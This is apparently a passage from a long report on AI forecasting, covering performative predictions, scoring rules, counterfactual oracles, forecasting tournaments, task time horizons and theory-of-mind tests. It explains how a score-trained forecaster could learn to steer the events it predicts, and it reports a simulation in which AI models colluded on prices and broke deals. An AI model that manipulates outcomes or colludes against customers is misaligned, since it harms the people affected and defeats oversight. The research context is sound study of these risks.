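Forecasts of human affairs often affect the events they predict, a possibility that both arguments so far leave out. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Such a prediction can be self-fulfilling. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and charges him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default.

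A forecaster's incentives change when its forecast affects the outcome. Suppose a newspaper's AI system publishes a probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run, and customers read it before deciding whether to withdraw their money, so the actual chance of a run becomes 0.1 + 0.8*p*. A report of 80% makes a run 74% likely, and a report of 20% makes it 26% likely. Only a report of 50% would be accurate, because *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*p* only when *p* = 0.5.

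| Published probability | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.196 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.196 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The expected score is 0.1 + 0.6*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, and therefore worst, at the honest report of *p* = 0.5. The Brier score rewards honesty when the forecaster can't affect the event, but here an extreme report makes the event more predictable, which improves the expected score by more than the 10-point error worsens it.

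A system trained on its score alone would learn to report 0% or 100%, and it would score equally well whether its report calmed the customers or ruined the bank. It would not need theory of mind, since it could discover by trial and error that extreme reports score well. So a pure forecaster could end up steering people without modeling them, even if no one gave it a goal beyond accuracy.

The bank example comes from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), which uses a more complicated formula for the customers' reaction. In that version, the accurate reports would be 10%, 60% and 90%. But the report with the best expected Brier score is 100%, which makes a bank run 94.6% likely.

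Choosing another scoring rule does not solve the problem in general. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster with no influence over the outcome can maximize their expected score only by reporting honestly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every such rule, a forecaster with influence sometimes does better by misreporting, even when exactly one report would be accurate. For yes-or-no questions, they can design a rule that keeps the error as small as they like if the forecaster's influence is limited, but the rule is impractical because it has to penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With more than two possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

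*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also found that strictly proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the outcomes they predict, though it constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in its model.

Changing the training procedure is more promising. The developer can publish a forecast, observe how often the event then happens, and train the system to match that frequency as if it were fixed. In the simple bank example, a report of 90% makes the chance of a run 82%, so the next report is 82%. That report makes the chance about 76%, the next makes it about 70%, and the reports approach 50%. The training never rewards the system for moving the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this repeated retraining converges if the scoring is suitable and people do not react too strongly to changes in the forecast.

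But a forecast of 50% is accurate and nearly useless. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that this can happen much more widely. An algorithm that can randomize its reports can always find calibrated forecasts of social events, however the forecasts affect people. Yet these forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes, and can even have the worst expected score available. Someone who checked only their calibration might conclude that the forecaster was excellent and had no influence on events.

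### Removing the incentive to steer

A forecast can prevent the event it predicts. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above one half. The outbreak happens unless the government imposes distancing, so no single probability can be right. They instead propose forecasting an outbreak if the government does nothing and no outbreak if it imposes distancing. Both statements are true whatever the government decides, as long as the forecast affects the outbreak only through that decision.

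Conditional forecasts are thus the way to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, and planners need them too. But Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary scoring rules can still reward dishonesty, because a forecaster is scored only on the action taken. Suppose a ministry will choose whichever of two relief programs has the better forecast, and their true chances of success are 60% and 5%. If the forecaster is honest, the ministry picks the first program and the expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). If the forecaster instead reports 0% for the first and 5% for the second, the ministry picks the second and the expected score improves to 0.0475. The false forecast is never scored, because nobody tries the first program.

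As one remedy, Boeken and colleagues propose combining the accuracy score with a reward for how well the decision turns out. This can restore honest reporting, but it also gives the forecaster a stake in what people do, which a pure adviser was not supposed to have.

Another remedy is to score only forecasts that nobody read. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a counterfactual oracle. (This is the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, not the Armstrong of the conflict studies.) Occasionally, at random, the system's answer goes only to an automatic scorer, which waits for the event and then rewards the system for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the system gets no reward, whatever the outcome. The system has no reason to steer its readers, because it is rewarded only for answers that can't influence anyone.

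The drawback is that the system predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. If a bank run had a 20% chance without any forecast and a 26% chance once a forecast of 20% was published, the system would still forecast 20%. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company that would have earned 6 if nobody had read the forecast earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6 was published. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones.

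The design also works only for questions that a machine can score reliably. If people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle may start predicting the effects of the second oracle's answer.

People who ask for a warning often want a forecast that ignores its own effect. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks about future risks hopes that somebody will act on the predictions and make them false. A health ministry, for example, wants to know how bad an epidemic will be if nobody intervenes. If the warning leads people to contain the epidemic, an ordinary Brier score would count the forecast as a mistake.

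The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms* that predictions about people are often "power plays in disguise", and that people who accept them let somebody else decide their future. In *Prophecy* (2026), an interview about her book of the same name, she gives the example of hiring software that rates an applicant as unemployable. If most employers use similar software trained on similar data, they all reject him, and the vendor can then cite his unemployment as proof of accuracy. No scoring rule would fix this, because the rejections make the prediction come true. The software's designers may not have wanted to influence anyone, but harm still results from giving a forecast authority over someone who can't contest it.

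Véliz goes further and says that predictions about people become more accurate because someone is determining what they do. That is too strong, since the students who acted out the Euphrates dispute predicted its outcome well and could not have influenced an event of 1975. Véliz also advises people to distrust predictions. If the bank's customers paid less attention to the forecast, the 0.8 in the formula would shrink and there would be less to gain by steering them. But a forecast that nobody acts on is worthless, as the farmer's frost forecast was when she would have covered her crop every night anyway.

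### Modeling people and manipulating them

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a more general case for caution about systems that model people. They were writing about future AI systems with very broad abilities, and they wanted more research on ways to make such systems safe without giving them models of human preferences or behavior.

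Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern is that an AI system's work is harder to check if the system models people. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city and engineers review the design. If the system models transit well but barely models people, a design that looks good to the engineers probably is good. If it also models what engineers approve of, the design may look good because the system has learned to satisfy them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past exams instead of the subject, which makes a high score weaker evidence of what the student knows.

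This objection applies only partly to forecasting, because forecasts can be scored against outcomes such as election results or grain prices, rather than by how convincing a human judge finds them. This protection is weaker for forecasts about distant events and for the explanations that come with forecasts. People have to judge those themselves, and a system that understands its readers could learn to write explanations that persuade them.

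Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about mistakes in building the system. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change could turn a system that models people accurately into one that uses those models against them. A good psychological model would help a system foresee which loopholes its overseers will miss and how they will respond to what it does. Such a model could also make errors worse. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of the objective, a puzzle-solving system would fail at puzzles, but a system built to satisfy human preferences might work to frustrate those preferences.

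Two of their other concerns are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and a system built to predict people might develop parts that pursue their own aims. They think human modeling increases the second risk only slightly.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models would be difficult. People want AI systems to be useful, and most ways of specifying what is useful draw on human preferences. Even a task that seems independent of people contains information about them, since a transit network serves passengers and a puzzle reflects the person who designed it. Explicit instructions usually leave out something that matters, and nobody has a good way to fill the gaps automatically without modeling what people meant. Systems that model people may also perform better. Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider their arguments decisive.

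The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah discussed the essay with Garrabrant and argued that keeping AI systems ignorant of people would mean giving up much of the oversight of their reasoning. That oversight is part of how people make the systems safer, and a system is likely to learn about people in order to satisfy its overseers. Garrabrant replied that manipulation and poor oversight are both serious risks, and that far fewer researchers work on avoiding human models. Shah thought it much less likely that anyone would succeed with very little human modeling, and wanted more work on oversight.

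A commenter on the essay questioned whether modeling people is close to manipulating them, and gave the example of a data scientist in a police department who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so that they can concentrate on those. Nobody would say that this model is close to committing the perfect crime.

The example shows that the claim is wrong as a general rule. The police model has no goal, no search and no power to act, and a small programming error would not give it any of them. But a model of people can be dangerous without being close to manipulation. A burglar who got hold of this one could look for the kinds of burglary with the lowest predicted chance of being solved. He would then be supplying the goal, the search and the power to act, which are the same parts that turn a forecaster into a planner. Kumar and Garrabrant's warning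 applies much better to a general agent, which already has all three and could use whatever it learns about people to pursue its goals.

Shah did see value in steering AI toward work that needs little understanding of people, such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing. Forecasting harvests and storms also needs little understanding of people, unlike forecasting elections and negotiations. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that a system trained in an artificially generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Most AI systems that now forecast world events are built on language models, which learn from human writing. Developers can't prevent these systems from forming models of people, but they can influence how much further training improves those models.

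## Forecasting tournaments and trials: how accurate AI forecasts are and whom they help

By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human ones on questions in public tournaments. This supports only part of the case for advancing forecasting. Tournament questions are mostly about what will happen, but decision-makers also need to know what their own choices would change. Users of the most accurate systems also include traders who profit at other people's expense.

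### How a live tournament works

Live forecasting tournaments score predictions about events that haven't happened when the predictions are made. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series of them called FutureEval. The spring 2026 questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. The tournament had 173 bots, or automated forecasters, and 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

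A language model can't have memorized the answer to a question nobody can answer yet. With past questions, it may have read the outcome in its training text, or its search tool may find an article from after the event. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by using questions from October 2025 and letting the models search only a frozen collection of web pages from that time. They still had to exclude Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, because it showed signs of knowing the outcomes.

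### The claim of parity with superforecasters

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI forecasting, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who forecast unusually well in psychologist Philip Tetlock's research. Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from data series such as share prices. The other half, the "market questions", come from platforms where people bet on events or estimate their chances.

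To score accuracy, ForecastBench adjusts the Brier score for question difficulty, takes its square root, subtracts that from 1 and multiplies by 100. Perfect foresight scores 100, and saying 50% every time scores 50. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that superforecasters score 68.9 and the best specialized AI systems score 68.8, both far short of perfect foresight. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models with no special tuning score a little over 61. Harford explains that a forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that later happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that didn't.

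In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Its p-value was 0.41, so if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41% of the time. The test therefore didn't detect a difference in accuracy, though one may still exist.

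Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. In April, superforecasters had led the nearest AI system on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The institute considers market questions the better test of humanlike skill because they often require judgment about a one-off event. Questions from data series reward looking up many past figures, which language models do well.

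Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the dispute, but some of its objections are strong. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Superforecasters usually do better in teams. The AI systems have kept improving since then and have answered different questions. The institute concedes that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time, and that the margins of error overlap considerably. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

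The other objection is that AI forecasters may simply copy the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's probability from ten days before their answers are due. Good Judgment noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, so the model may have added almost nothing to them. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, found that 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than the price they were shown. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median seemed to do better. But chance alone would produce about two such results among so many entrants, and neither remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of entrants. Dominus still takes both results seriously because other people had singled out these forecasters before the analysis.

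A forecaster who submitted the market price unchanged would score about 70.9 on the market questions. The superforecasters, who had also seen the price, scored 4.7 points more than that, and Cassi scored 5.7 points more. The institute's own baseline models, which lack search tools, scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, still less than they would have scored by copying it.

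When traders already follow an event closely, a finance ministry would therefore learn less from most AI forecasters than from the market price. The AI forecasts might still contain information that the price doesn't reflect. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from active prediction markets. It was less accurate than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the price gave better predictions than the price alone. Many of a ministry's questions also have no market, and an AI that forecasts those more accurately than skilled people could be very useful.

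### Professionals against bots

FutureEval avoids an outdated human baseline because professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). With a p-value of 0.935, this is almost no evidence that the professionals were better. A year earlier, the professionals had won by about 20 points.

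| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals (0 = equal) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus compares the logarithms of the two teams' probabilities. On yes-or-no questions, a deficit of 20 points means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. For a deficit of 0.26 points, the figure is 99.7%.

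Only the best bots, working as a team, were on par with the professionals. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points in the summer. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, compared with nine of the top ten in the spring. AI forecasts vary widely in quality, so anyone choosing a forecasting product still needs to know its record.

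A model with a good overall record can be much less accurate in some subjects than in others. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that language models' accuracy depended heavily on the topic and the wording of the question. Adding recent news helped in some subjects and hurt in others, where the models gave too much weight to rumors and the latest events. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course, a pattern common in finance and epidemics. A health ministry that picks the model with the best average score could therefore get a worse epidemic forecast than a lower-scoring model would give.

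Both people and AI systems also forecast AI progress poorly. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. A single miss like this could be chance, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a run of similar underestimates. These errors matter for AI safety because its advocates are unusually willing to act on forecasts.

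### What would happen if

A cabinet considering a tariff needs to know how its choice would change the chance of sanctions, and an accurate conditional forecast may not show this. Suppose half of the leaders who threaten sanctions are bluffing. Bluffers impose sanctions 20% of the time and serious leaders 80% of the time, whether or not the other government answers with a tariff. Governments can often tell the two apart, so they impose a tariff on 60% of the bluffers and 10% of the serious leaders. Sanctions then follow 29% of the time after a tariff and 62% of the time without one. Both numbers are correct, but a cabinet would be wrong to read the difference as the effect of a tariff, because in this example a tariff has no effect.

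A causal forecast estimates what would happen if, for example, the government imposed a tariff and everything else stayed the same. Alexander, who interviewed researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that a system could approximate one by making conditional forecasts for many combinations of circumstances and then varying only the decision. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a team of people to forecast but easy for a machine. At least one company does something like this, though Alexander knew of no study of how well it works.

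Another approach is to forecast only certain kinds of decisions. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes a product for choices that one person will make soon and can't easily reverse, when the forecaster has the full context. The reasoning is that if the forecaster knows everything the person deciding knows, her choice reveals nothing more about the situation, so any remaining difference comes from the choice itself. In the sanctions example, the forecaster would need to know whether the government privately thought the leader was bluffing.

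Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones and seemed partly to misunderstand what a condition was. The researchers he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions but would catch up gradually. They expected a better measurement within a few months.

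Part of the difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened after a different decision. The institute gets around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play it forward again. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a first version, in which a forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about turns 90 to 270. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, make the change and score the forecast against what happens in the altered game.

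The researchers have tried two changes so far, switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models in the comparison predicted the altered game better when they knew about the change than when they didn't, but their forecasts could still be poor. In a small control test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition with no content. With the switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always forecasting 50%.

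Lee and colleagues describe these causal tests as demonstrations. The rival civilizations in Freeciv also follow fixed rules, so a model can predict them without facing an opponent that adapts. A good score would show that an AI system can trace the effects of a decision, but a finance ministry would still not know how well the system could predict a foreign leader's response.

### Events that depend on one person

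Whether better forecasting requires better modeling of people depends partly on where today's forecasters go wrong. ForecastBench divides questions by source and FutureEval by format, and neither division cleanly separates questions about individual decisions, such as a president's, from questions about aggregates, such as inflation. Their results are consistent with AI doing better on aggregates. On ForecastBench, AI systems caught up with superforecasters on data series in May 2026, before they did on market questions. In FutureEval's spring tournament, the bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on questions with numerical answers and lost by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions.

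But Metaculus warns that these samples were small, with 21 numerical questions. ForecastBench's market questions also don't always depend on somebody's decision. Good Judgment's examples include whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

Liptay and colleagues provide more direct evidence, though they don't report separate accuracy scores for the two kinds of question either. Their company, FutureSearch, gave several leading models 1,417 past questions, mostly on politics, policy and economics. Expert forecasters then reviewed 130 of the worst forecasts by the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6. They thought most of the 130 were sound but found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Some were errors of technique, such as relying on a base rate after circumstances had changed. The errors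 about the world were mostly about what political and business leaders wanted or whether they would do what they said.

One question was whether Nigerian university staff would begin a new national strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. Opus 4.6 gave this a 72% chance, largely because the union's president had said that the next phase would be total. A more accurate forecaster built by FutureSearch gave it 30%. It took into account that negotiators had made progress on five of seven demands and that the union usually gave the government a few weeks' grace after suspending a short strike. The two sides reached an agreement, and there was no new strike.

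Another question was whether Brazil's lower house would approve a long-delayed recycling and waste bill. Opus 4.6 searched for bill numbers and procedural news and gave it a 30% chance. It did not factor in that the government might want the law passed before Brazil hosted the United Nations climate summit. The more accurate forecaster did, and gave the bill a 70% chance. The house approved it 12 days before the summit opened.

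These cases support the view that forecasting politics well requires understanding people. But the understanding was fairly general, much like that of the students who played Iraqi and Syrian officials. It meant knowing that threats can be bargaining moves and that a host government wants something to show its guests. A manipulator would want to know a particular leader's fears or weaknesses, and neither forecast required that.

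The more accurate forecaster also differed from Opus 4.6 in ways that had little to do with understanding people. A language model ranked the considerations in each explanation. The motives and power of leading figures were among the top three in 43% of the better forecaster's explanations and 34% of Opus 4.6's. The gap was much wider for considering how its own forecast might be wrong, at 38% and 10%. Liptay and colleagues caution that their selection of questions may partly explain why so many serious errors were about leaders. Still, a developer could probably improve a forecaster considerably by making it more self-critical, without teaching it anything new about people.

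### People who forecast with AI

An early trial suggested that AI assistants help people make better forecasts. In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people forecasting questions and let some of them consult an assistant that ran on GPT-4 Turbo. Those with the assistant were 24–28% more accurate than a control group. A version that followed good forecasting practice helped, but so did one that was deliberately overconfident and neglected base rates. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the information the assistant gave or from having to think the question through, rather than from the quality of its probabilities.

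That assistant belonged to a generation of AI that forecast much worse than good human forecasters. Somebody with average skill in 2026 might do best to accept a specialized system's answer, given the gap between 62.8 and 68.8 on ForecastBench. But de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI for research and to supplement their own analysis, and that the question now is how much human supervision still adds. If he is right, AI may account for some of the professionals' success in tournaments.

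Schoenegger's trial measured the accuracy of forecasts, but a more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better decision. De Neufville observes that decision-makers often don't know what to do with a single probability, and need to know why an event is likely and what would make it less so. Harford adds that making a forecast can be valuable in itself because it gets experts and officials to think through the possibilities together. He cites work by Tetlock and colleagues showing that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization. Officials who buy a forecast without helping to make it miss these benefits.

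The clearest benefit so far is that good forecasts have become cheap. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander writes that hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. He asked FutureSearch's system whether Americans would get half as many respiratory infections by 2040, and in five minutes, for $8, it gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10% depending on the wording. Their agreement suggests that the $8 forecast was a reasonable substitute for a more expensive human one, though it doesn't show that the forecasts are right.

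Some of these forecasts are free. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) published probabilities from FutureSearch, Preseen and a third company, Mantic, alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. It included the AI systems' reasoning, so readers could dispute a specific step instead of only accepting or rejecting the number.

### Traders and the value of a private forecast

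The same companies' systems can also make money for whoever controls them. The founder of one AI forecasting company told the blog Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder said his system was beating the stock market by 25%. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, believed these self-reported figures but acknowledged that the second result could be luck.

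Prediction markets are close to zero-sum, so a winning trader's profit comes from other traders, as the speculator's did with the frost contracts. Competition erodes that profit here too. Once several traders have bet on the same forecast, a finance ministry can read the better estimate from the market price for free. Even a lone trader reveals part of the forecast, because buying raises the price. The founder who reported the $2 million said he could not do it again, since there was only so much easy money on Kalshi and people with similar systems had begun to compete for it. Alur and colleagues similarly suggest that the spread of AI forecasters may make prices in financial markets harder to predict.

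Wide access therefore shifts the gains, after a delay, from the owner of a private forecast to everyone who can use the information. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialized forecasters. That delay is short for a government planning a port terminal, but the reported winnings on Kalshi were made in only seven months. The firms with the most computing power could also stay ahead by answering more questions sooner, even if everybody used the same model.

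Access to AI forecasts matters less when the forecast is about how an action will affect someone else. Astral Codex Ten predicts that political consultants will ask AI forecasters how likely their candidate is to win if the campaign runs one advertisement or another. Rival campaigns with the same system might cancel out some of each other's gains. A voter could consult it too, but knowing the candidate's chances would not tell her whether the advertisement was misleading. The consultant's question is causal, like the cabinet's question about the tariff, so better causal forecasts, which decision-makers need most, would help both the consultant and the cabinet.

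## Tests of long-horizon planning and of modeling opponents

The best AI models succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person more than three working days. This is strong evidence of long-horizon planning, but the tasks include no opponent trying to make the plan fail. Researchers mostly use games to study planning against opponents. In these games, some programs have beaten the best human players without modeling them, and some language models have misjudged a rival's next move even though they described the rival's thinking well.

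### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's ability to complete long tasks by its time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a professional ten hours. The model itself would usually take less time, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

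METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's horizon is *h*, the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon has at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to 6.75 hours, so the horizon is much shorter for planning that has to be reliable.

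The curve also averages over very different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, the leading model had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, a pace at which horizons grow tenfold in a year. METR needed the new tasks because only 31 of the 228 in its previous collection took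 people eight hours or more, and it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

The growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size in the November figure would put the true horizon between about 12 and 62 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising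 it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Models are weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, the best recent models had improved on this task in a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

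Results from ordinary work are more modest too. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such company data with extrapolations from METR's measurements. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap probably arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, while a researcher's request often depends on things she has not written down.

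### Plans that somebody resists

If a programmer's first repair of a software bug fails, she can try another a minute later, and the bug will be the same. The cabinet in the sanctions case faces an opponent that can respond to its plan. Once the larger neighbor notices that the government is looking for other steel buyers, it can offer those buyers a better price or threaten the company building the port terminal. The neighbor can learn from each successful step what to block next, and the government can't start the two years over.

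METR gives a similar warning about its own measure, noting that most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success. It also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) likewise contrasts self-contained benchmark tasks with real work, which often involves other people. A long horizon shows that a model can keep track of a goal, notice mistakes and recover from them, all of which a contested plan requires. But it does not show whether the model would foresee how a rival will respond to the plan.

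In Vending-Bench, a test built by the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year, includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the model, and averages the results of five runs. According to AI Engineer's write-up of a talk by the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson, he wanted to test whether a model could keep a business running through many successive decisions, whereas most tests asked single questions. Andon Labs later added Arena, in which several models compete.

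In a 2026 Arena test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a simulated busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that the models began coordinating prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

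The final balance reflects every part of running the business, so Claude may have predicted its rivals better or simply bought better stock. The emails are more informative about the risk because they show that the models could recognize a shared interest and propose a deal that would have served it at the customers' expense. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that misconduct was more pronounced in Arena than in the version without competitors. Because rivals give a model someone to collude with or betray, a planning test without them can miss both behaviors.

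### Passing the false-belief test

Psychologists test theory of mind with stories about a person who believes something false. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. Psychologists then ask where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move it. Somebody who tracks only the marble will say the box. Children usually begin to get this right at around four.

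Language models began to pass such tests within a few years. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), the psychologist Michal Kosinski wrote 40 false-belief tasks. He added versions of each story in which the person knew the truth, and versions with the details reversed, so that a model couldn't succeed by always naming the object's original location. A model got credit for a task only if it answered all eight versions correctly. The oldest models solved none, early versions of ChatGPT solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children do.

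Others doubted that the models had learned to track beliefs. The training text of language models contains many discussions of Sally and Anne, so a model might recognize the plot and supply the usual ending. Tomer Ullman tested this in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one standard story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes that it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it was full of chocolate.

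Although the model that failed is old, the problem with the test remains. Once researchers publish a story, later models may train on it, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that they can handle a new one. The test's questions also prompt a model to consider false beliefs, which an opponent in a negotiation won't do. Researchers have therefore moved toward testing whether a model uses what it knows about someone's beliefs when no question points to them.

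### From belief to behavior

Suppose the potato chips in a can at a supermarket are moldy. Mary picks up the can and walks to the cashier. Does she know about the mold? Will she pay for the chips or report them? If she pays, is that reasonable? Anyone who understands that Mary can't see inside the can will answer that she doesn't know, that she will pay, and that paying is reasonable.

This story comes from *SimpleToM* (2024), a dataset by Yuling Gu and colleagues that asks all three questions about each story. The awareness question tests explicit theory of mind, which is recognizing what someone believes. The other two test applied theory of mind, which is using knowledge of that belief to predict or judge behavior. Gu and colleagues found a large gap between explicit and applied scores in the leading models of 2024, and the results varied greatly by type of situation.

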